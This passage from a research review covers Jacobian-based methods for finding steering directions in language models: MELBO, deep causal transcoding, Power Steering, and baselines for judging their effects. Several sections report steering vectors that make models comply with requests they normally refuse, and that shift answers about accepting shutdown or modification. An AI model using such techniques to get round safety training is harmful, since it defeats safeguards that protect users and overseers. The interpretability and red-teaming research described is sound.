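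None of the three factors depends on how much ordinary activations vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove that gain doesn't determine variance, using two directions with exactly the same gain in every context. The response to the first is constant, while the response to the second changes sign from token to token and between contexts, so averaging removes it. Suppose ordinary activations have a variance of 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second. The averaged Jacobian then keeps a direction with about 1% of the variance and drops an equally influential one with 99%. Swapping the variances would reverse the percentages without changing the Jacobians.

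Gurnee and colleagues report measurements consistent with this. They define the J-space as the set of activations that are positively weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of activation variance, but their intervention experiments suggest that it plays a large role in what models can report.

Yan and colleagues propose a closer link between the averaged Jacobian and ordinary activity. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of later activations from earlier ones:

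$$\mathbb{E}[J]=\operatorname{Cov}(F(h),h)\,\operatorname{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

If activations were Gaussian, averaging local responses to hypothetical pushes would give the same matrix as fitting a line to undisturbed data. But Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations, with their extreme values, are far from Gaussian. The two methods disagree badly in the two-cluster example above, where every local slope is zero, so the average is zero, while the best-fitting line rises from 0 to 10 between −1 and +1, a slope of 5. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and derive the size of the error. In Qwen3-8B, they find that the error is largest in early layers, where the J-lens also works worst.

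Even an average over many positions may reflect only a few of them. Yan and colleagues measure how strongly a push at each position affects each later position, and find that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Some of these pairs link a token to itself or its near neighbours, and others involve a few hub positions that affect, or respond to, many others. When they build the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest effects, it gets better at reading out the correct intermediate concepts. This suggests that large effects carry useful information, but that an averaged gain poorly describes a typical position.

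Ostrow and colleagues test their three factors on four open models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They average the Jacobian from the middle layer to the last over 512 Wikipedia articles and take its top 50 singular vectors. They then measure each factor on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes, none of which they used to choose these directions. All three factors fall steadily from the first singular vector to the fiftieth, and the selected directions are consistently more coherent than random ones. These patterns appear in new text, so the directions aren't just products of chance in the Wikipedia sample. However, they tried only one source layer and one range of lags for each model, so the result may not hold at other depths.

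They also measured the principal components of the source activations, the directions along which ordinary inputs vary most. These had surprisingly large magnitudes compared with random directions, and in Qwen3-14B they matched the J-lens directions after the first five. In these models, later layers tend to respond strongly to directions that ordinary inputs use heavily. The mathematics permits any relation between gain and use, so this link must come from the trained weights, and researchers must check it for each model and direction.

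## Experiments that search for the most amplified directions

The simplest way to check that link is to find a trained network's most amplified directions, push along them and see what changes. Researchers first did this with image generators, where the changes are visible in the images.

### Image generators

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns a list of random numbers (the latent vector) into an image. Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, computed the Jacobian from the latent vector to the image and moved the latent vector along the Jacobian's leading right singular vectors. In a GAN trained on celebrity photographs without attribute labels, the first two directions changed the length of the hair and the angle of the face, the third shortened the fringe, and the next few changed the background and the hair colour.

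Each direction's meaning held only near its starting point. When Ramesh and colleagues followed the top direction from four different faces, it changed the viewing angle of one, the gender of another, the hair length of a third and the hair colour of the fourth. To get directions that meant the same thing everywhere, they trained new GANs with a penalty that lined up the top singular vectors with fixed latent coordinates, so their list of interpretable edits is partly a result of this training. In the GAN with 32 such coordinates, they give interpretations for 19, and several overlap. For example, three change both hair colour and hair style, and two open the mouth.

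Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many steps, gave similar results. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) used power iteration to find the changes to a half-finished image that most affect the network's narrowest internal layer, and kept about 50 directions. Moving along them altered age, species or texture, but the researchers had to look at edited pictures to work out what each direction meant. Some directions mixed attributes, so adding a beard to a woman's face turned her into a man, which Park and colleagues explained by the scarcity of bearded women in the training data. Other directions caused abrupt jumps. *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026) still uses the technique, taking the leading right singular vectors as the directions along which a diffusion model's output varies most.

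GANs are a favourable case for inferring importance from gain. Their latent vectors usually come from a distribution with the same spread in every direction, so a push of a given size is equally typical in all of them, and the directions with the highest gain are also the ones that change the output most in normal use. The effect is also measured on the generated image, so a large effect is a large change in what the network produces. In language models, by contrast, activations vary far more along some directions than others, and the effect is usually measured at a hidden layer.

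Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, had less success applying a related idea to language models. They wanted coordinates for a network's activations that would make its computation easy to follow. At each layer they dropped directions with almost no variation and rescaled the rest so that activations on ordinary inputs varied equally along all of them. They then computed the Jacobian to the next layer for every input in a dataset, stacked these Jacobians, and took the right singular vectors of the stack. Unlike averaging, stacking keeps a direction whose effect changes sign between inputs.

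In a small transformer that does modular addition, and in an image classifier, the new coordinates were better than principal components at isolating the features that mattered for later computation. In the small language models GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, the features were no easier to interpret than principal components, and the interactions between them stayed dense. Mack has pointed out that these Jacobians span only neighbouring layers. But Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a version that measured effects at the final layer and got similar results, so the short span may not be the whole explanation.

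### MELBO: a search with a fixed-size push

Mack and Turner gave the name "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", or MELBO, to the problem of bringing out behaviour that a model has but does not normally show. Researchers now use the name for the search method in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. In its simplest form, the method looks for the direction $\theta$ that maximises

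$$\sum_t\lVert F_t(h+R\theta)-F_t(h)\rVert^2,\qquad \lVert\theta\rVert=1$$

where $t$ runs over the token positions in the prompt and $F_t$ gives the target activation at position $t$. The search has five steps:

1. Choose a prompt, a source layer, a target layer and a push size $R$, then run the model undisturbed and record the target activations.
2. Start from a random vector of length $R$. Add it to the output of the source layer's MLP block at every position, and run the model as far as the target layer.
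3. Compute the gradient of the objective, move the vector a little way uphill and rescale it to length $R$. Repeat this between 100 and 1,000 times.
4. Begin again from a new random vector, and keep it perpendicular to all the vectors found so far.
5. Add each finished vector while the model writes a full answer, and read the answers.

The search in the first four steps is based only on how much a vector changes the target layer, not on the text the model writes. At the fifth step, a person decides whether the change means anything.

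Fixing $R$ stops the search from increasing the objective just by making the push longer. The perpendicularity rule stops it from finding the same vector repeatedly, and Mack found the rule particularly useful in larger models. But the rule can exclude a pathway's own direction if that direction isn't perpendicular to the ones already found. The objective also has many local peaks, and each run climbs one near its starting point, so the later vectors are not simply the second, third and fourth most amplified directions. Mack hoped that different peaks would correspond to different behaviours.

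If $R$ is too small, the text doesn't change, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of the prompts Mack tried, a "Goldilocks" range in between produced text that was fluent but different. Mack had the impression that random vectors have no such range. Finding the range meant trying several sizes and reading the results, so the choice of $R$ involves some human judgement about which outputs look interesting.

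In the main example, Mack and Turner report 32 perpendicular vectors for Qwen-14B-Chat, all found with a single request that the model normally refuses. Most only made the model rephrase its refusal. Mack picked out four that did more. Two led the model to comply, and two led it to treat the request as a question about a game.

The game vectors carried over to other prompts. With one of them, Qwen answered ordinary questions about taming animals or mining diamonds as if they were about Minecraft. It also made mistakes about the game, such as recommending fish for taming a wolf. Without the vector, it correctly recommended bones when asked about Minecraft by name. So the vector brought up a coherent topic but disturbed the model's knowledge of it, which is not quite what one would expect from cleanly switching on a pathway.

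The vectors that only produced rephrasings are equally relevant to the high-impact principle, because the search optimised all 32 vectors for a large change at the target layer. If the rephrasing vectors changed that layer about as much as the interesting ones, then a large downstream effect is a poor guide to meaning, even among directions found by optimising for it. If they changed it much less, some runs had got stuck at low local maxima. Comparing the objective values of the two groups would show which is true.

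Arithmetic gives a clearer measure of success. Mack ran the search on the base version of Qwen-1.8B, which wasn't trained as a chat assistant. The prompt contained one solved example that showed only the answer, followed by a new problem: a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b? The example encourages the model to guess, and it got only 11% of problems of this form right. Seven of the 32 vectors made it write out the steps instead, and one of these raised accuracy to 63% on problems with other numbers. On the original prompt, the steered model first guessed 80, then worked through the steps to the correct answer of 99.

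Mack also searched for changes to a whole weight matrix. One change made the model always answer arithmetic questions in Portuguese, with different mistakes for different numbers. The model still answered new problems in Portuguese, but its reasoning did not carry over. The search also had mixed results with behaviours that Mack had planted in a model.

### Deep causal transcoding

Mack's follow-up of December 2024, *Deep causal transcoding*, starts from the hypothesis that many behaviours depend on a shallow circuit spread over several layers. An early component writes a summary of the request to the residual stream, and a later one reads the summary and writes a decision about what to do. If so, a simple model with one hidden layer should be able to imitate a deep slice of the network:

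$$\hat\Delta(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i\,\sigma(v_i\cdot\theta)\,u_i$$

This is the sum of simple pathways introduced earlier, except that all $m$ terms, or factors, share one fixed curve $\sigma$ and each has its own strength $\alpha_i$. The input directions $v_i$ then serve as steering vectors. Unlike MELBO, which used only the size of the change at the target layer, this model must also predict the direction of that change.

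The obvious way to fit such a model would be to try many random pushes and record what happens. That is very wasteful in thousands of dimensions, because a random push barely overlaps with any $v_i$. Mack instead matches the derivatives of the simple model to those of the real network at the starting point. The choice of $\sigma$ determines which derivatives count. A linear $\sigma$ uses only the Jacobian, and a quadratic one uses only the second derivatives. The third choice, $\sigma(x)=e^x-1$, has derivatives of every order equal to 1 at zero, so it uses them all. In that case, fitting the model amounts to maximising

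$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,u_i\cdot\Delta_R(v_i)-\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,(u_i\cdot u_j)\left(e^{v_i\cdot v_j}-1\right)$$

where $\Delta_R(v_i)$ is the real change at the target layer after a push of size $R$ along $v_i$, averaged over token positions and prompts. The first sum rewards factors with large effects, and the second penalises pairs that have similar inputs and similar outputs. With only one factor, the best $u$ points along the change itself, and the first sum is then proportional to the length of the change. The exponential version is therefore close to running MELBO for many vectors at once. It is also much faster: Mack found 512 vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model in about 30 seconds on one GPU.

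Mack compared the versions on Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat, with layer 10 as the source, layer 20 as the target and 512 factors each. The data were 521 requests that the model is supposed to refuse. The score was the difference between the model's logits (raw outputs) for a first word that signals compliance and for one that signals refusal. Mack fitted each version to the first 2 to 16 requests in a shuffled list, chose the best of its 512 vectors using the first 32 (including those used for fitting), and tested that vector on the last 100. Mack repeated this procedure for ten random shuffles of the data.

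The exponential version did best, followed by the quadratic version, but both scored around 8, which means odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favour of the complying word. The exact Jacobian did far worse than any other version, with its best vector scoring about −6, or odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of refusal. Oddly, a cruder linear version that measured the target layer through only 32 random projections also scored around 8.

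Mack attributes the ranking to overlap between features, which a Jacobian's singular vectors cannot separate because they are perpendicular. But this doesn't explain the result of the cruder linear version, whose input directions are also perpendicular singular vectors, so something else must account for most of the gap between −6 and 8. Each of the cruder directions might blend many of the exact ones, and some blends might happen to suit this behaviour.

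It is also hard to credit curvature alone for the success of the quadratic and exponential versions, because both start their search from the directions found by the cruder linear version. Since the scores were so close, Mack recommends trying the linear version first for someone who expects one particular behaviour. Mack recommends the exponential version for listing many behaviours, because the linear version can yield at most 32 useful directions from 32 projections.

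### Power Steering

*Power Steering*, which Omar Ayyub posted in March 2026, goes back to the exact Jacobian between a source and a target layer. The method uses power iteration to find the Jacobian's top right singular vectors, then adds them to the activations as steering vectors. It computes several vectors at once and makes them perpendicular to each other after each round. Five rounds were enough for every model and pair of layers that Ayyub tried, and required roughly 15 passes through the network per pair.

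That is fast enough to search every pair of layers. For Qwen3-8B and a single prompt, finding 12 vectors for every pair took about half an hour on eight GPUs. Ayyub then added each vector and measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions with and without it. Generating text is slower, so Ayyub did it only for pairs with a vector whose KL divergence was above 0.5.

High KL divergence was useful for filtering directions, but it was a poor predictor of meaningful changes in the text. Often the model only changed its formatting, or wrote one nonsensical token and then continued almost exactly as before. Pushes at very early layers had large effects on the predictions but could make the text incoherent. Lower-ranked singular vectors sometimes shifted the predictions more than the top one did, so the direction with the largest effect at the target layer did not always have the largest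 effect on the output.

Measuring the effect at the output from the start would avoid this mismatch, and *an exploration of the j lens* does this by using the singular vectors of the Jacobian from a layer to the output scores as steering vectors. But a large change in the scores doesn't always change the predictions. For example, raising the scores of all tokens by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged.

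The size of the push also caused problems. Most early experiments used a fixed size of 10, but the typical length of MLP outputs in Qwen3-8B varies about fiftyfold between layers. A push of 10 was about as large as the whole output in early layers, where it produced gibberish, and tiny compared with the output in late layers, where it had little effect. Some of the apparent differences in influence between layers therefore came from the fixed size. Setting the push to 0.35 times the length of the residual stream made the results more consistent.

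Ayyub got the strongest results from prompts with two competing responses, such as complying or refusing. The direction that changed which response the model gave was often the top singular vector, and for a given source layer it hardly depended on the target layer. For source layer 14, the top vectors for target layers 19 and 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. Vectors from different source layers pointed in unrelated directions, although they had the same effect on behaviour. On coding and storytelling prompts, most vectors changed only the style or format.

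The arithmetic experiment repeated Mack's on a newer base model, Qwen3-1.7B. Here too, the prompt gave the model examples with bare answers, and it solved only about 6% of similar problems. Ayyub searched all 378 pairs of layers. The best vector, found between layers 7 and 25, raised accuracy to 90% and made the model write out its working. Another, found between layers 9 and 18, also worked well. Ayyub then tested both on several kinds of problem:

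| Problems | Layers 7 to 25 | Layers 9 to 18 | No push |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same form as the search prompt | 80.0% | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Two-digit addition | 71.2% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Three variables | 85.0% | 90.0% | 6.2% |
| Chained operations | 83.8% | 90.0% | 11.2% |
| Easy word problems | 94.4% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| Hard word problems | 68.0% | 54.0% | 79.0% |

The vectors work on prompts other than the one that produced them, but only on problems that assign values to variables. The model already multiplied two numbers correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly, so the vectors don't teach it arithmetic. Ayyub suggests that they may just help it read the format. On easy word problems the model had almost no room to improve, and on hard ones both vectors made its performance worse, possibly because the push size was tuned for the variable problems and was too large for the others.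 When the model always chose the most probable token instead of sampling, the effect sometimes disappeared and the model returned to its usual guessing.

### Is the arithmetic direction naturally present?

Pushing a model's activity along a direction can produce sensible behaviour even if the model never uses that direction itself. Ayyub therefore ran the model without a push and projected the source layer's MLP output at the last token of the prompt onto each steering vector, then divided the size of the projection by the size for random directions. A ratio above 1 means that the model's activity lies along the vector more than along a random direction. For each pair of layers, Ayyub tested the useful vector, which ranked second by gain, and the top-ranked one, which did not help with arithmetic.

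| Prompts | 7 to 25, useful | 7 to 25, top-ranked | 9 to 18, useful | 9 to 18, top-ranked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic, as in the search | 3.68 | 0.34 | 2.18 | 0.20 |
| Chained operations | 2.97 | 0.21 | 1.61 | 1.34 |
| Easy word problems | 2.79 | 0.35 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Hard word problems | 2.70 | 0.26 | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| Word problems without maths | 0.60 | 1.33 | 5.37 | 1.74 |

The useful vector from layers 7 to 25 has a high ratio whenever the prompt involves maths and a low ratio otherwise, as one would expect if it were part of how the model processes numbers. The useful vector from layers 9 to 18 has by far its highest ratio on prompts with no maths, and Ayyub thinks it represents a more general question-answering mode. The two vectors had similar effects on arithmetic, but they may play different roles in the undisturbed model.

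This is better evidence of ordinary use than a high gain, because it is measured without perturbing the model, but it is still fairly weak. The activations have 2,048 dimensions, so even a ratio of 3.68 means the direction accounts for only about 7% of the length of the MLP output and less than 1% of its squared length. If the comparison is with the average random projection, then for any one activation, about one random direction in 12 would also have a ratio above 2.18, and about one in 300 would exceed 3.68.

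The ratio is also unsigned. A push along the vector makes the model show its working, but an activation pointing the opposite way would give the same ratio. The direction is most strongly present on the arithmetic prompts, where the undisturbed model guesses and gets nearly everything wrong, so its presence isn't enough to produce step-by-step working. The model might need more activity along the direction before the behaviour starts, the activity might have the wrong sign, or later layers might not normally respond to it. Reporting signed values, and then removing the direction on problems where the model does show its working, would help to separate these possibilities.

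### Why the linear method did badly in 2024 and well in 2026

Ayyub compared Power Steering, MELBO and contrastive activation addition on Qwen3-14B, using multiple-choice questions about whether the model would accept being changed or shut down. Power Steering and MELBO each produced 12 vectors from a single prompt, with layer 7 as the source and layer 32 as the target. Contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference between a model's activations on examples of opposite behaviour, used 150 prompts.

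Power Steering and MELBO had similar effects, and their vectors overlapped far more than expected by chance. Both moved the model's answers further than the contrastive vector did. However, with every method, the model still favoured the unwanted answer on many questions. Large pushes with Power Steering or MELBO also made the model increasingly fail to give a clear answer, which never happened with the contrastive vector. Finding the singular vectors from 32 prompts instead of one did not obviously improve the results.

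Results were similar on a larger benchmark. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, ICML 2026) tested the three methods on seven sets of questions about risky AI behaviour. Power Steering and MELBO performed very similarly when measured by the model's scores for the first token of its answer, but MELBO had a modest advantage when another language model judged full answers. Both did better than contrastive activation addition, including when a vector found with one question set was tested on the others.

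The exact Jacobian came last in Mack's comparison but nearly matched a nonlinear search, the original MELBO, in Ayyub and Strand's. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Mack compared the exact Jacobian with versions that have 512 factors and start from the cruder linear method. The models, layers and behaviours also differed. A model's choice between two lettered answers may be easier to change than a refusal that safety training has reinforced. But Power Steering did work on refusals in Qwen3-8B, so an easier task can't be the whole explanation.

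Mack's method and Power Steering also differ in how they combine changes across token positions, which is less visible but may matter more. Mack averages the change at the target layer over token positions and prompts before measuring its length, so opposite changes at different positions can cancel. Power Steering adds up the squared changes at every position, as MELBO does, so opposite changes don't cancel. The two "linear methods" therefore decompose different matrices and may well find different directions.

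Push size is another possible explanation. Mack used one calibrated value of $R$ for all the versions, so a vector that needed a bigger push would have looked useless. Ayyub tried a range of sizes in both directions and plotted the results. They also selected vectors differently. Mack chose one vector from 512 and then scored it on separate requests, while Ayyub chose from 12 by looking at their effects on the evaluation questions. Ayyub's method should make the selected vectors look somewhat better than they are. It should inflate the results for MELBO and Power Steering about equally, but not for the contrastive method, which had only one vector.

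*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* provides independent evidence that linear predictions can still work for pushes big enough to change what a model writes. It reports steering experiments on 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers pushed along the J-lens vector for one word and used the averaged Jacobian to predict how the probabilities of all the other words would shift. In 18 of the models, the push made the chosen word the most likely one at least 92% of the time. Across all 19, the predicted and measured shifts had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with almost zero when the researchers shuffled the words. These vectors came from known words and not from a search for high gain, so the results are little evidence about which search is best. But they make it less likely that the exact Jacobian failed in 2024 simply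 because linear approximations are inaccurate at useful push sizes.

A direct test would compare the exact Jacobian, the cruder linear version, MELBO and the exponential version on the same model, layers and prompts. Each method would supply the same number of vectors, with each vector's push size tuned on separate data. Measuring the change with and without averaging over positions would show whether cancellation was the cause.

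### Choosing the best of many vectors

In all of these experiments, researchers try many vectors and describe a few. Mack discussed four of 32 in the main MELBO example. Ayyub's search over 378 pairs of layers would have produced 4,536 arithmetic candidates if it used 12 vectors per pair, as the larger search did. The choice of push size, sign, prompt and layers adds chances to find something, as does deciding what counts as interesting only after seeing the text.

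Choosing the best-scoring vector from many inflates its score. Suppose that 378 vectors all have no effect, and an experimenter tests each one on 20 problems that the model solves 6% of the time. In nearly nine out of ten such experiments, the best vector would score at least 25% and appear to have quadrupled the model's accuracy.

No amount of searching among useless vectors would plausibly produce the 90% score on arithmetic, and the same vector still scored 80% when Ayyub tested it separately on problems of the same form. Selection probably explains some of the drop, although the two sets of problems may also have differed in difficulty. Mack's 63% was far above the 11% baseline too, so these vectors do change how the models approach the problems.

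Selection undermines the inference from those vectors to the high-impact principle, which is about high-gain directions in general. There could be one excellent vector among thousands even if nearly all the others were meaningless. This hardly matters to an auditor, but someone who wants to use gain as a sign of importance needs to know how often high-gain directions are meaningful.

The few available hit rates are low. In the MELBO experiments, 7 of 32 vectors made the model show its working on arithmetic, and most of the vectors in the main example did nothing of interest. Among highly amplified directions, those with more gain don't seem much more likely to be useful. In both arithmetic cases, the second-ranked vector worked but the top-ranked one did not. In the comparison on Qwen3-14B, Ayyub picked vector number 9 of 12. The singular values were nearly equal after about the first five,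 which makes individual vectors in that part of the list unreliable, yet some of the useful ones came from there.

Even a good hit rate would need a baseline. If the model is about equally likely to guess or show its working, many different pushes might change which it does, and a search that ignored gain might do just as well. A fair trial would fix the layers, push size and scoring rule in advance, then score every top direction and an equal number of directions chosen without regard to gain.

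## Comparisons with random and other reference directions

Whether an effect is abnormally large depends on what it is compared with. Mack and Turner compared their vectors with random vectors of the same length, but reference directions can be chosen without regard to gain in several other ways. The choice matters a good deal, and in one case a better baseline removed most of an effect that had puzzled interpretability researchers.

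### What to compare with

If a searched vector has a much larger effect than uniformly random vectors of the same length, its length can't explain the difference. But the difference may only mean that the searched vector lies along directions in which activations normally vary. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along most others. A uniformly random vector lies mostly in the directions with little variation, to which later layers may never have learned to respond.

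To rule that out, an experimenter can draw random vectors with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ as real activations. For small pushes in $d$ dimensions, the average squared gains under the uniform and covariance-matched baselines are

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(JJ^{\top})}{d}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\operatorname{tr}(J\Sigma J^{\top})}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Suppose activations have 2,000 dimensions but vary along only 100 of them, with equal variance in each. The gain is 3 along those 100 directions and 1 along the rest. A uniformly random push then has a typical gain of 1.18, and a covariance-matched push has a gain of 3. A searched direction with a gain of 3.6 looks about three times as influential as the uniformly random push but only 1.2 times as influential as the covariance-matched one.

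Covariance doesn't capture all the structure in real activations, which may, for example, form clusters. A stricter baseline is the difference between two real activations. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a mixture of features that the network represents, some with a negative sign. A direction that beats this baseline has more influence than a typical mixture of that kind. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) uses another intermediate control, drawing pushes from the space of the activations' top principal components to rule out that any direction along which the data vary would have the same effect.

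A search can find directions that exceed these baselines even in a random network, so exceeding them does not show that training produced the amplification. Testing that requires running the same search on an untrained copy of the model. The copy produces no meaningful text, but an experimenter can still compare how far the gain found by the search exceeds the typical gain in each network.

### Whether random pushes fade

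Mack's case for using a deep slice of the network relies on random pushes fading with depth. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports something similar for steering vectors. After the injection, the residual stream gradually became more similar to the undisturbed one, and the part of the difference along the injected vector shrank exponentially. This is evidence that later layers suppress the push and don't just fail to respond to it. However, a push can shrink along its original direction while growing along others, so its total length may not have fallen.

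Recovery also depends on the layer. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) replaced activations in Llama 3.1 8B with points on a grid spanned by two principal components. Activations displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards their undisturbed path, while those displaced at layers 0 and 31 often ended up far from it. The experiment used a single prompt and tracked recovery only in those two dimensions, not in the other 4,094.

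Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, report instead that small random perturbations grew in the first layers, levelled off and fell only at the end. They attribute the growth to attention and MLP blocks, and report that normalisation and residual connections counteract it. If random perturbations can grow, a gain above 1 is not evidence that a direction is special, at least for perturbations near the start of the network. The premise that trained networks damp most perturbations is therefore too broad. It needs to be stated for a particular source and target layer, with a baseline measured for that pair.

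### Plateaus and stable regions

The effect of a random push also depends heavily on its size. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 small on snippets of 10 tokens. Near the start of the network, they rotated the last token's activation towards random directions without changing its length. The KL divergence of the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Such a rotation moves the activation by 68% of its own length, so even very large pushes had little effect. They call this flat stretch an activation plateau. It disappeared when they started from an artificial activation drawn from a normal distribution.

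Part of this flatness comes from KL divergence, which grows with the square of the change when changes are small. Its curve therefore starts flat even if the network responds in exact proportion to the perturbation. But this would also flatten the curves for artificial activations, so it can't explain why they differ from the curves for real activations.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, avoided the problem by measuring distance at the last layer. They took two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". After the first layer, they replaced the last token's activation with a blend of the two prompts' activations, moving from one to the other in 50 steps. The output hardly changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle and then levelled off. For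 prompts with similar meanings, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They conclude that activation space contains stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that dissimilar prompts fall in different regions.

Janiak and colleagues also ran the comparison on untrained OLMo models, which have random weights. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, these models' curves were close to straight lines. The curves became sharper with training, and larger models had sharper curves. So training produces the jumps, which supports one premise of Mack's argument, although Janiak and colleagues blended real activations and did not search for amplified directions. They saw similar patterns in several other model families, though Gemma was a notable exception.

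On a plateau, the output still responds to small pushes, but weakly. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, shrank one token's input vector by a small fraction and measured the change at every later layer. In Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL, the change was nearly proportional to the size of the push when the push was small, up to about 10% in Gemma. Jaca and colleagues found that the response grew as the push size to the power 0.993, where 1 means exact proportionality. A Jacobian at the starting point can therefore describe the plateau accurately but give little information about how far away its edge is.

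Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Activation plateaus* that each layer of GPT-2 Large flattens the plateaus and sharpens the boundary a little more. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The norm of the MLPs' Jacobians peaked at the boundaries, so a large gain may depend as much on where an activation sits as on the direction of the perturbation.

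This suggests that a fixed-size search such as MELBO finds directions in which a boundary happens to be close. In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, every push ended at a real activation, so the far side of the boundary was a state that the network reaches on ordinary text. A vector found by search may lead to a state that the network never reaches on ordinary text.

Heimersheim and Mendel suspected that plateaus are a form of error correction. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features overlap and interfere, so later layers should ignore small stray amounts of a feature and respond only to larger ones. If so, there would be good reason to expect high-gain directions to be features. But a commenter on their post objected that a model with linear features could produce the same curves without storing more features than dimensions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations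 composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) also found that artificial activations built from SAE features with realistic statistics lacked the plateaus that surround real activations, so plausible sums of features don't always have plateaus.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoder errors

Heimersheim and Mendel's second result held up less well. GPT-2's predictions changed sooner when they pushed an activation towards another real activation than when they pushed it towards a covariance-matched random one. They took this as a sign that the network is especially sensitive to its own features.

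Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. Moving an activation $x$ towards a target $y$ means adding a multiple of $y-x$, which adds some of $y$ but also removes some of $x$. Much of the effect might come from removing $x$, so they instead moved $x$ along the difference between two other activations. This reduced the effect for both real and random targets, and the gap between them nearly vanished. Heimersheim later added a note to the original post saying that he was less confident in its result.

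The better baseline also changed the interpretation of a finding about SAEs, which never reconstruct activations perfectly. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's activations with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. For comparison, he replaced each activation with a random point as far from the original as the reconstruction was. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. The SAE errors seemed to lie in the directions that most affected the predictions, and Gurnee called them pathological.

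Lee and Heimersheim repeated the analysis on about 2 million tokens and confirmed that reconstructions do far more damage than uniformly random points. But pushes of the same length along covariance-matched or real differences generally did almost as much damage as the reconstructions. At layer 6, the SAE errors and the covariance-matched pushes had nearly the same KL divergence, across SAEs that use different numbers of features per activation. At other layers the agreement varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why it depends on the layer.

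The original ratios also make the difference look larger than it is. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so a uniformly random push would need to be only about 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as the error to do the same damage. The baseline comparison removes the reason for thinking that the errors do unusual damage for their size, but it doesn't show that they are random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm.

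Mack and Turner's contrast with random vectors has the same weakness as Gurnee's, since some of it may only reflect where activations normally vary. But Lee and Heimersheim's results also support the high-impact principle. Covariance-matched pushes affect GPT-2 more than uniform ones, so on average the model responds more to the directions it ordinarily uses. Ostrow and colleagues' results for principal components support the same conclusion.

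Individual SAE features are a harder case for the principle. All the types Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than uniformly random directions, but only some had more effect than covariance-matched random directions. They expected the strongest effects from end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's predictions, either alongside its activations or instead of them. But at similar sparsity, the purely end-to-end features had the weakest effects. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that these features are spread more evenly over activation space. If so, features learned to preserve predictions had less influence because influence depends partly on closeness to the high-variance directions.

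### Follow-ups on larger models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked a more precise question: is the network more sensitive to a direction than to mixtures of it with others? They pushed along two directions at once at an early layer, and recorded how large each mixture had to be before the effect at the second-to-last layer crossed a threshold. They then fitted the curve

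$$\left(\frac{x_1}{r_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{x_2}{r_2}\right)^p=1$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the parts of the push along the two directions, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the push sizes at which each direction alone crosses the threshold. If $p=2$, the curve is an ellipse and mixtures work as well as the pure directions. If $p>2$, a mixture needs a bigger push. When the two directions are equally sensitive, an equal mixture needs a push $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as long as either direction alone. The table gives the exponents for Gemma-2-9B and the extra length this formula implies for each.

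| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Extra length for an equal mixture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contrastive (from paired prompts) | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Averaged differences of real activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |

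Contrastive directions also had exponents above 2 in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. This is the best evidence so far that networks respond differently to meaningful directions than to realistic controls. The averaged differences are a particularly good control because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built them the same way as the contrastive directions, except that the paired prompts shared no concept.

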